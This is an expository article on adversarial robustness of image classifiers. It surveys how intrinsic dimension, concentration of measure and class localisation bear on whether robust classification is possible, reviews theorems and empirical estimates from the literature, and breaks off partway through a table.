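# Adversarial robustness and the dimension of data, decision regions and learned features

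## What is meant by robustness, dimension and concentration?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Most of the research concerns neural networks that sort images into classes. Such a network can correctly classify nearly every photograph in a test but misclassify altered copies that a person cannot tell from the originals. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

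Many explanations of this weakness appeal to dimension. An image is a point in a space with thousands of coordinates, one for every number in the image file, and distances and volumes behave strangely in such spaces. Some researchers conclude that a network can be robust only if something is low-dimensional or sits in a small region, but they differ on what that something is. The literature uses "dimension" for at least five quantities and "concentration" for two properties with opposite implications for robustness, so two papers can make claims that sound the same and still disagree.

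### Robustness, measured and proved

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier gets it wrong, although its true class is unchanged. A norm measures the size of the perturbation, and the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, regardless of how many others change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual l-infinity budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031.

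Neither the l-infinity norm nor the l2 norm measures what a person sees. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the whole image by ε have the same l-infinity size. Their l2 sizes are very different. In an image with d values, changing every value by ε gives an l2 size of ε√d, so a fixed l-infinity limit allows larger l2 changes as images grow. Converting a theorem about one norm into a theorem about the other therefore introduces a factor that depends on dimension.

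Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. A network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses as its standard case a network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

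Researchers cannot test every perturbation, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that image, but a better attack might succeed where these failed, so the published score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certified defence supplies a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the prediction for a given input. The share of inputs with both a correct prediction and such a proof is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

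### Five quantities called dimension

The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates of the input. A 28 by 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 coordinates. A 32 by 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072. A 224 by 224 colour photograph, a common input size for the ImageNet collection, has 150,528. Enlarging an image raises this number without adding content.

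The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary locally. One set of test images shows a single face at 64 by 64 pixels under changing pose and lighting. The ambient dimension is 4,096, but the accepted intrinsic dimension is 3, because three numbers are enough to identify each picture. The pictures lie on or near a curved three-dimensional surface, called a manifold, in the space of all images. A perturbation is on-manifold if it follows the surface, producing another plausible picture of the face, and off-manifold if it leaves the surface.

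Inside a network there is the width of a layer, meaning the number of values that the layer computes. Width is a design choice and says little about how much of the available space the network uses. A layer of 512 units may produce activations that vary almost entirely along ten directions. The effective dimension of the features is the number of directions that carry most of the variance, and one common measure of it is the participation ratio. Take the covariance matrix of the activations, whose eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions, and compute

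(sum of the eigenvalues)² ÷ (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

If four directions each have variance 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If the variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 169/103, or about 1.6, because one direction has most of the variance. The ratio ranges from 1 to the number of coordinates.

The participation ratio can be lower or higher than the intrinsic dimension. A cloud with variances 10, 1, 1, 1 has intrinsic dimension 4 but a participation ratio of 1.6. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) describes a curve in 100 dimensions whose coordinates are sin t, sin 2t and so on up to sin 100t. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1, but over a full period its coordinates have equal variance and no correlation, so its participation ratio is 100. The ratio measures only spread along straight directions, so it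 is the same for this curve as for a uniform ball in 100 dimensions.

Finally, there is the dimension of a decision region, the set of all inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. Salvatore and colleagues study the part of that set where the network is more than 90% confident. If confidence varies continuously with the input, every point in this high-confidence region is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also in the region. In the strict sense, the region therefore has the full dimension of the input space, whether or not the network is robust. Networks can still differ in how far the region extends in each direction, but only an effective dimension, computed from a sample of points in the region, reflects this. Its value depends partly on how the researchers drew the sample.

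### How low is the dimension of image data?

A popular way to estimate intrinsic dimension is the two-nearest-neighbour method of Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For every data point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. In a high-dimensional space, volume grows so fast with radius that the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first, while on a line it is often much farther. If d is the intrinsic dimension, half of the ratios should lie below the d-th root of 2, which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.035 in twenty dimensions. The method discards the largest tenth of the ratios and fits d to the distribution of the rest. The density of the data cancels out, provided it is roughly constant out to the second neighbour.

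Two related methods are also common. Maximum-likelihood estimation applies the same reasoning to several neighbours at once. Local PCA counts the straight directions needed to describe a small patch of data. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran all three methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used maximum likelihood with 3 to 20 neighbours.

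Stanczuk and colleagues proposed a quite different method based on a diffusion model, a network that generates images by learning to remove noise. When a little noise is added to an image, the learned correction points almost straight back to the data surface. Many such corrections around one image span the off-manifold directions, and the number of directions left over is the intrinsic dimension. The method returned 11 and 51 on spheres of known dimension 10 and 50. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a diffusion-based estimate for MNIST.

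| Method | MNIST (ambient 784) | CIFAR-10 (ambient 3,072) |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA, Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 |
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbours, Haldar and colleagues | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours, Haldar and colleagues | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| Maximum likelihood, 3 to 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues | 7 to 13 | 13 to 26 |
| Diffusion model, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* | 97 | – |

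Estimates of dimension vary widely between methods. The neighbour methods put the dimension of CIFAR-10 at about twice that of MNIST, while local PCA puts it at a quarter of MNIST's. Estimates for MNIST range from 7 to 97. For single digits, *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, where Haldar and colleagues get 13 and 14 from two nearest neighbours.

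Part of this is probably due to a difference of scale. Neighbour methods compare whole images with one another, and when the number of images is limited, even the nearest ones are some way apart. The diffusion method looks at the immediate surroundings of a single image, where small wobbles in the edge of a pen stroke also count as directions. Facco and colleagues show the effect with a flat plane plus faint noise in twenty other directions. With about a thousand points the estimate is 2, but it climbs as the points get denser and the noise begins to affect it. For handwritten 2s they chose 13.4, the value at which the estimate stayed level, and warned that using all the images would give too high an estimate. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) likewise finds that estimates for the digit 1 move from 8 to 13 with the scale of measurement for each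 of six estimators.

The rest is error, which can make an estimate too low or too high. Distance-based methods tend to give low estimates when the true dimension is high, because the number of samples needed for accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. Uneven data can also distort their estimates. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) built a data set of known dimension 70 whose points differed in overall amplitude. A calibrated estimator with an excellent record on clean benchmarks returned 22.8. Noise in a small sample can instead make estimates too high. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes a test in which the two-nearest-neighbour method, given 500 noisy points in 32 dimensions, returned 18.7 for a set of true dimension 1.

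It is also disputed whether intrinsic dimension changes with image resolution, which matters here because several arguments depend on the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension. When Haldar and colleagues rescaled ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches from 64 to 320 pixels a side, the two-nearest-neighbour estimate rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. The diffusion-based estimate for MNIST, however, falls from 97 to 30 when the images shrink from 28 to 12 pixels a side. These results come from different data sets and methods, so they do not strictly conflict, but they give reason not to assume that resizing always leaves the intrinsic dimension unchanged.

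The estimates support fairly well any argument that requires only that the data have far fewer dimensions than pixels. Even 152 dimensions is about a fifth of 784 pixels, and the CIFAR-10 estimates are around 1% of the ambient dimension. The estimates are not reliable enough for an argument that depends on the actual dimension, or even on which of two data sets has the higher one.

### Two opposite meanings of concentration

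Concentration of measure means that almost every point in a space lies close to any set that fills a fair share of it. Many high-dimensional spaces have this property. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, about 45% of the surface lies more than 0.1 away from a given hemisphere. In 3,072 dimensions, less than one part in a million does. If a classifier gets the inputs in that hemisphere wrong, or assigns them to some other class, then a small change is enough to make it fail on nearly every input it classifies correctly. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affect robustness, use "concentration" in this sense, for how fast a region of errors grows when expanded slightly, and treat it as harmful to robustness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, derive a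 limit of this kind on robustness for data on a sphere.

Other authors call a data distribution concentrated when nearly all its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. Pope and colleagues call natural images "highly concentrated" in this sense, because pixels drawn at random hardly ever form a meaningful picture. "Localised" is a less confusing word. The condition is weaker than it sounds, because a region that restricts each of 3,072 pixel values to half its range fills less than one part in 10^900 of the space.

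Localisation helps robustness because it can leave gaps between classes. Suppose each class occupies its own small region and any two regions are more than 2ε apart. A classifier that assigns every input to the nearest region then correctly classifies every input perturbed by at most ε, whatever the ambient dimension. Data that filled the whole space evenly would leave no such gaps. A localised distribution makes robustness possible but does not guarantee it, because regions of small volume, such as two thin sheets, can still almost touch.

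A single data set can be both localised and subject to concentration of measure. Points spread evenly over a 500-dimensional sphere inside the space of CIFAR-10 images are highly localised, because they occupy no volume in that space, but concentration of measure still applies along the sphere.

### The linear argument

The oldest argument that dimension causes fragility does not rely on manifolds. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each value of the input x by a weight from w, adds up the results to get w·x, and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. To raise the output as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative weight. This shifts the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average size of a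 weight stays fixed, the shift grows in proportion to the number of input values, even though none of them changes by more than ε.

Keeping the average weight fixed as d grows makes the weight vector longer, which makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. If the vector instead has length 1 and entries of equal size, each weight is 1/√d and the shift is d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d. At ε = 8/255 this is about 1.7 for d = 3,072 and about 12 for d = 150,528. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels. If each value goes up or down by ε at random, independently of the others, the typical shift is only ε, or 0.031. On a CIFAR-sized image, the chosen perturbation therefore causes a shift 55 times as large as the random one, which fits the observation that networks tolerate noise far better than attacks.

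Whether a shift of 1.7 matters depends on how large w·x was. Tanay and Griffin object that if images get bigger while their pixel values and weights keep the same distribution, w·x grows as fast as the attacker's shift, so the ratio stays constant. They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, with fifty times as many coordinates. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. The l2 perturbation that fooled them on 99% of the digits was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. They also built two classes of 100 by 100 images with noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right. A linear classifier separates them perfectly, and the only way to push an image across the boundary is to turn its right half grey, which a person would notice.

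The smallest l-infinity change that brings an input to the boundary is |w·x| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the explicit perturbation, twice that size, that reverses the sign of the output. Whether high ambient dimension makes the classifier vulnerable, the point in dispute, depends on how the weights relate to the data. When the class difference is spread over all the pixels and aligned with the weights, the numerator and denominator grow together, so extra dimensions do no harm. When w·x stays modest while the weights spread over more coordinates, as happens if w points in a roughly random direction relative to the data, the fraction shrinks like 1/√d.

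The argument is even weaker for deep networks because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues held that they are close enough to linear, and an attack based on that assumption, a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, fooled the networks they tried. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later measured how networks behave along such steps and found considerable non-linearity within small perturbations, with more in the attack direction than in random ones. The linear explanation is therefore at best incomplete, even though the attack it suggested works.

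High ambient dimension therefore makes fragility easy to produce but not inevitable, at least for linear classifiers. The evidence has to show whether a network can resist small, chosen perturbations only if the data, the decision regions or the network's internal features are low-dimensional or confined to a small region, and if so, which of the three must be.

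## Does high-dimensional input make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The linear argument covers one simple kind of classifier. In 2018 several groups used concentration of measure to prove theorems that hold for any classifier but make assumptions about the data.

### Why most points lie near a boundary

Suppose a classifier labels every point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and one class's decision region covers just under half of the sphere. A point in that region withstands every perturbation of size ε only if it lies more than ε from everything outside the region. The number of safe points therefore depends on how much of the sphere lies within ε of the outside.

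An isoperimetric inequality is a theorem about which shapes have the least boundary for their size. On a sphere, it implies that if a set covers at least half of the surface, the points within ε of that set cover at least as much area as the points within ε of a hemisphere. This applies to the region outside a class whenever that region covers at least half of the sphere, however intricate the classifier's boundary is.

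In high dimensions even a hemisphere grows very fast. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, give a short explanation. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is typically about 1/√n, or 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. Nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, and a hemisphere only has to expand slightly to take in the whole band. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a precise version, in which the expanded hemisphere misses at most

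√(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05 this is about 1.3%, so some 97% of a region that covers nearly half the sphere lies within 0.05 of its edge.

Being close to a boundary is a flaw only if the true class is the same on both sides. If the true class changes at the equator, a perfect classifier must change its answer there too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example that treat this case differently. The strictest requires the classifier's answer on the perturbed input to differ from that input's own true class, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. The looser two require only that this answer differ from the classifier's answer on the original input, or from the original's true class. All three nearly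 coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbations are too small to change the true class, but some of the theorems involve larger perturbations.

### Four theorems and their assumptions

Gilmer and colleagues studied the task of classifying points by which of two concentric spheres in n dimensions they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, which limits the average distance to about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Doubling that limit would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

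A very small error rate can be enough to produce adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no mistakes when they tested it on 20 million more. An attack that moved only along the inner sphere, so that the true class could not change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors when they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions.

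The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. A simpler network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited data. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid was the wrong shape along more than half of its axes, and it had adversarial examples. Robustness is therefore possible on the high-dimensional spheres, but high dimension makes an error rate harmful even when it is far too low for ordinary testing to detect.

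Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the sphere with something closer to photographs. They assume that a generator produces each image from a list of d random numbers with a normal distribution, as many image-generating networks do, and that the generator is smooth. If its Lipschitz constant is L and no class takes up more than half of the images, then a fraction of at least

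1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/2L²)

of the images lie within η of another generated image with a different label. For η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to be about as long, as vectors, as the lists that produce them, their length is roughly √d, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large and L is not. The number of pixels does not appear. The dimension that matters here is d, which is much closer to the intrinsic dimension of the data than to the ambient dimension. The theorem applies to human vision as well. If people really do resist small perturbations, Fawzi and colleagues conclude, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images.

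In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) showed that the argument requires only concentration, not a particular shape or generator. Suppose that a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and that expanding any set that holds half of the probability by a distance b leaves out less than 1%. If expanding the set of errors by b covered less than half of the probability, the points left out would hold more than half, so expanding them by b would reach some of the errors. That is impossible, because every point left out is more than b from any error. At least half of all inputs are therefore within b of an error, and expanding by b again leaves out less than 1%. On a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, b is about 0.05, so for any classifier with a 1% error rate, 99% of the sphere is within about 0.10 of an error.

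The result covers all normal Lévy families, a class of spaces in which the part left out shrinks like exp(−kb²n) for some constant k. This class includes spheres and normal distributions with equal spread in all directions. It also includes any list of n independent quantities when distance is the number of entries changed, and changing around √n entries is then enough. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so photographs do not obviously qualify.

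Shafahi and colleagues drop the requirement that the classifier make errors. They place images in the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assume that the probability density of a class never exceeds some value U. A class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1, the lowest possible value, and a class confined to a small volume has a large U.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Classifiers covered | Dimension that matters |
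|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere | Any that makes some errors | Dimension of the sphere |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth function of normally distributed noise | Any, if no class exceeds half of the data | Number of noise inputs |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any strongly concentrated space | Any with enough errors | Dimension of the space |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Class density never above U | Any, even a perfect one | Ambient dimension |

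### The bound on the cube

The proof by Shafahi and colleagues begins with a class whose decision region fills at most half of the cube. The outside fills at least half, and an isoperimetric inequality for the cube limits the volume that lies more than ε away from it, in the l2 norm, to exp(−πε²)/(2πε). A class whose density never exceeds U can have at most U times that much probability in the safe volume. So for a random image of the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or can be fooled by a change of size ε is at least

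1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The theorem as first printed has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected to π by following the proof.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l2 change of 1 is a root-mean-square change of 1/√3,072 per value, or about 4.6 grey levels out of 255. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, it is less than one grey level. The formula does not include the number of pixels, but the same total change is less visible when it is spread over more of them.

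The case U = 1 is extreme because two classes that each fill the cube evenly overlap everywhere, and no classifier could tell them apart. Ten non-overlapping classes of equal volume need a U of at least 10, which lowers the guarantee at ε = 1 to 93%. That is still a strong result, and it holds even for a classifier that makes no mistakes on unperturbed images.

The answer depends heavily on the norm. For the l-infinity norm the formula is the same, but at the usual budget of 8/255 it gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. No proof could give a strong guarantee here, because a classifier that depends only on whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 splits the cube in half, and an l-infinity change of 8/255 reverses its answer on only about 6% of the cube, however many other pixels there are. When the attacker may instead change a few values by any amount, a separate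 theorem by Shafahi and colleagues does give a strong guarantee. With U = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough in over 99% of cases.

The assumption about density matters most. Even if a class only restricts each of the 3,072 values to half its range, U is at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound stays negative until ε reaches about 26, a root-mean-square change of 120 grey levels. Real images are much more restricted, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the bound was meaningless for the photographs they measured. If the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random noise before applying the theorem, but a thin layer in thousands of dimensions still has a tiny volume, so U remains enormous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also objects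 that, although most points of a high-dimensional blob lie near its surface, natural images need not be typical points. If they all lie near the centre, the argument does not explain why they are fragile.

### Adding pixels without adding content

Shafahi and colleagues showed that ambient dimension does not determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarged MNIST's handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the image grows from 784 to 3,136 pixels but shows the same digit.

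They proved that enlarging the images does not change the best achievable robustness. An l2 perturbation of size ε on the small image becomes one of size bε on the enlarged image, which is the same change per pixel. A robust classifier for small images can classify enlarged ones if each block is first averaged down to a single pixel. Averaging reduces any perturbation of size bε to at most ε, so the classifier remains just as robust relative to image size. Likewise, a robust classifier for large images can classify small ones if they are first enlarged. The bound is consistent with this result because the enlarged digits occupy only a 784-dimensional slice of the larger cube, which makes U infinite.

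In practice, networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool as the images of digits were enlarged, but adversarially trained networks did not. The l2 perturbation needed to fool an adversarially trained network doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels a side and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The change per pixel therefore stayed constant, as Tanay and Griffin had found for linear classifiers.

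Shafahi and colleagues then compared two data sets with almost the same ambient dimension, digits enlarged to 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to complexity, since photographs vary in many more ways than digits and so have a lower U. The comparison shows that something other than ambient dimension makes a large difference. It is weaker evidence that U is the cause, because they did not measure U for either data set, and CIFAR-10 is also a harder task on which networks make more errors.

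### Fragility from the network

Ordinary training made the networks more fragile at higher resolution, although the task was no harder to solve robustly. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) propose an explanation based on the network rather than the data. They point out that neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated at higher resolution, so extra pixels should help a classifier.

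Simon-Gabriel and colleagues start with the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the network's training error rises as each input value changes. For small l-infinity perturbations, its d entries act like the weights in the linear argument, so the possible increase in loss grows with the sum of their absolute values. That sum stays constant as images grow only if the typical entry shrinks like 1/d. But engineers start training with random weights of typical size 1/√d to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. In a network with a single neuron, the gradient entries are the weights, so the sum grows like √d. They proved that the same growth occurs at the start of training for nearly all standard feedforward designs, however the layers are arranged. Going from CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 photographs multiplies d by 49, which makes an untrained network about seven times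 as sensitive to the same change per pixel.

The proof covers only networks with random weights. For trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more heavily. Adversarial training with small perturbations is approximately equivalent to such a penalty, which grows with the perturbation budget. This is consistent with the results for the enlarged digits, where adversarial training removed the effect of resolution.

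Later theory has done more to extend the result for random weights than to explain training. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2021 proof by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri that small perturbations can fool multi-layer networks with random weights, again without any assumption about the data. They also cite their own proof that, for some data, a perfectly accurate robust network and a perfectly accurate fragile one can have almost identical weights. Training that rewards only accuracy would reward both equally. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real photographs also become easier to attack at higher resolution, but they leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

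### Measuring the concentration of real images

Researchers can estimate how far concentration limits robustness on a real data set. They choose an error rate, say 1%, and look for the set of images with that probability that grows least when expanded to include every image within ε of it. If even this set grows to cover 30% of the data, no classifier with a 1% error rate can have more than 70% robust accuracy. If it hardly grows, concentration alone does not prevent a classifier from being robust.

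Gilmer and colleagues tried this informally on MNIST. They cut off one end of the data along the direction in which the digits vary most. The resulting set contained 1% of the digits, and the average l2 distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The distance depends strongly on the direction of the cut. Along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, they found a set with only 0.01% of the probability at an average distance of 0.084. All directions are alike on an evenly covered sphere, so this difference does not arise there.

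In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a method with guarantees for estimating concentration from data. Because a data set is only a sample, searching over all possible sets can give a misleading estimate. For example, a set made of tiny dots around 1% of the sampled images would seem to hold 1% of the probability and hardly grow when expanded, but new images would almost never fall in it. They therefore search only among simple sets, which for the l-infinity norm consist of everything outside a limited number of boxes. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample and the number of boxes grow together at suitable rates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, in most of the settings they tried, the best robust models of the time fell far short of the limit that concentration implies.

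*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) searches instead among half-spaces, the sets on one side of a flat boundary. These are easy to expand because the boundary moves outwards by a fixed amount. For normally distributed data, they are also the sets that grow least in the l2 norm. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the new estimates were more accurate and strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' fragility.

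Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They trained generators with 100 noise inputs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, and compared their theorem with the size of the perturbations that fooled networks on a quarter of the generated images. They express size as a share of the length of a typical image.

| | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit from the theorem | 36% | 10% |
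| Networks with ordinary training | 0.4% to 1.4% | about 0.02% |
| Network with adversarial training | – | 0.2% |

Even the adversarially trained network was fifty times more fragile than the theorem requires. Part of that gap may come from the estimate of the generator's smoothness used to calculate the theorem's limit, which Fawzi and colleagues think was too cautious. When they instead measured perturbations to the noise inputs, for which the limit doesn't depend on smoothness, it was only two to seven times the measured values.

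These estimates do not show that anyone can train a classifier that reaches the limit. They concern only whether a set of errors with slow growth exists, and a learning algorithm may be unable to confine its errors to that set. The estimates also leave out the labels, so they allow errors where a sensible classifier would never make them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* argues that a realistic limit has to take the labels into account. Such a limit could be considerably stricter, so it is uncertain how much of the gap better training could close.

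## Must each class sit in a small region for robustness to be possible?

The theorems on unavoidable adversarial examples apply to data that spread widely through a space. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised (they say "concentrated"), with nearly all its probability in a region of exponentially small volume.

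### From a robust classifier to a small region

Pal and colleagues scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and assume that the data stay at least ε away from its edge. Suppose a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against l2 changes of size ε. Then at least one class has a share of at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region whose volume is no more than

C × exp(−nε),

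where C is the volume of the class's decision region. If K classes are equally common, the result holds for all of them, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest decision region in place of C.

The proof begins with a class whose robust error is at most δ. Such a class must exist because the overall error is an average over the classes. An image of this class is robust to every change of size up to ε only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside the class's decision region, A. So at least 1 − δ of the class lies in the core of A, the set of points in A at least ε from its edge.

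The core must have a small volume relative to A. The balls of radius ε around the core's points all lie inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that the n-th root of the volume of their union is at least the n-th root of the core's volume plus ε times the n-th root of the unit ball's volume. A's volume is at most that of the unit ball, so the core's volume is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times A's, which is less than exp(−nε) times A's.

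The result is weak when C is large. Pal and colleagues give the example of a collection of 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" has 95% robust accuracy against changes of any size. Its decision region for "dog" is the whole ball, so the dogs can be spread as widely as the assumptions allow.

### Small volume is not low dimension

Shrinking a 3,072-dimensional ball to 0.9 of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.9^3,072, or about exp(−324), which is less than 10^−140. The smaller ball still has an intrinsic dimension of 3,072, and its participation ratio is unchanged.

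The assumption about the edge already confines the data to a ball of radius 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, data spread evenly through this inner ball count as localised whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds only that the region is small compared with the class's decision region. If there are ten decision regions of equal volume, this comparison contributes one more factor of ten.

A robust classifier can exist even when the classes are not low-dimensional. Suppose two classes each fill a ball of radius 0.3, with centres 1 apart. The balls are 0.4 apart, so a flat boundary halfway between them still classifies every point correctly after any l2 change smaller than 0.2. Both classes vary equally in all 3,072 directions, but they satisfy the theorem because each fills only about exp(−3,699) of the unit ball. A class on a lower-dimensional surface is also localised, because it has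 no volume.

A classifier can be robust even when the classes cross. Pal and colleagues describe an example in which the classes are two very thin slabs that meet at right angles in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 2. Each slab spans the cube in n − 1 directions. A classifier exists whose robust error is at most about 2ε, or 10% for ε = 0.05, however large n is.

Robustness doesn't require every class to be localised, either. In another example from Pal and colleagues, the data lie on a sphere, which has no edge to stay away from. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, measured along the surface, and the other covers the rest evenly. The density of the first class rises without limit towards the pole, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness here. Pal and colleagues separate the classes with a flat cut at the edge of the first class, but a cut 0.8 from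 the pole is far more robust. Concentration of measure helps here because, in 3,072 dimensions, it puts nearly all of the second class close to the equator, about 1.57 from the pole. With the cut at 0.8, moves of up to 0.7 cause errors on no points of the first class and on fewer than one in 10,000 points of the second, even though the second class covers almost the whole sphere.

### What is enough for robustness

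Localised classes can still overlap, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a region that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of the class's probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Under these conditions, there is a classifier with robust error of at most δ + γ. They build it by expanding every region by ε, removing the overlaps and labelling what remains of each region with its class.

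The proof relies on the separation between the regions and never uses their volume. The 2ε in it cannot be replaced with ε, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better proof could do this. If two images of different classes are 1.5ε apart, an attacker can turn either of them into the image halfway between. Any classifier gives that image a single label, so it must get one of the two wrong.

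### How localised are real images?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three collections of colour images. They shrank the images to several sizes to change the ambient dimension while keeping the content the same. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

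Around the images of each class they fitted a box with sides along the class's principal directions. They then computed a localisation exponent,

λ = −ln(volume of the box) ÷ n,

where n is the ambient dimension. The typical side of the box, a geometric mean, has length exp(−λ). The table gives the average exponent over the classes.

| | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
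| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
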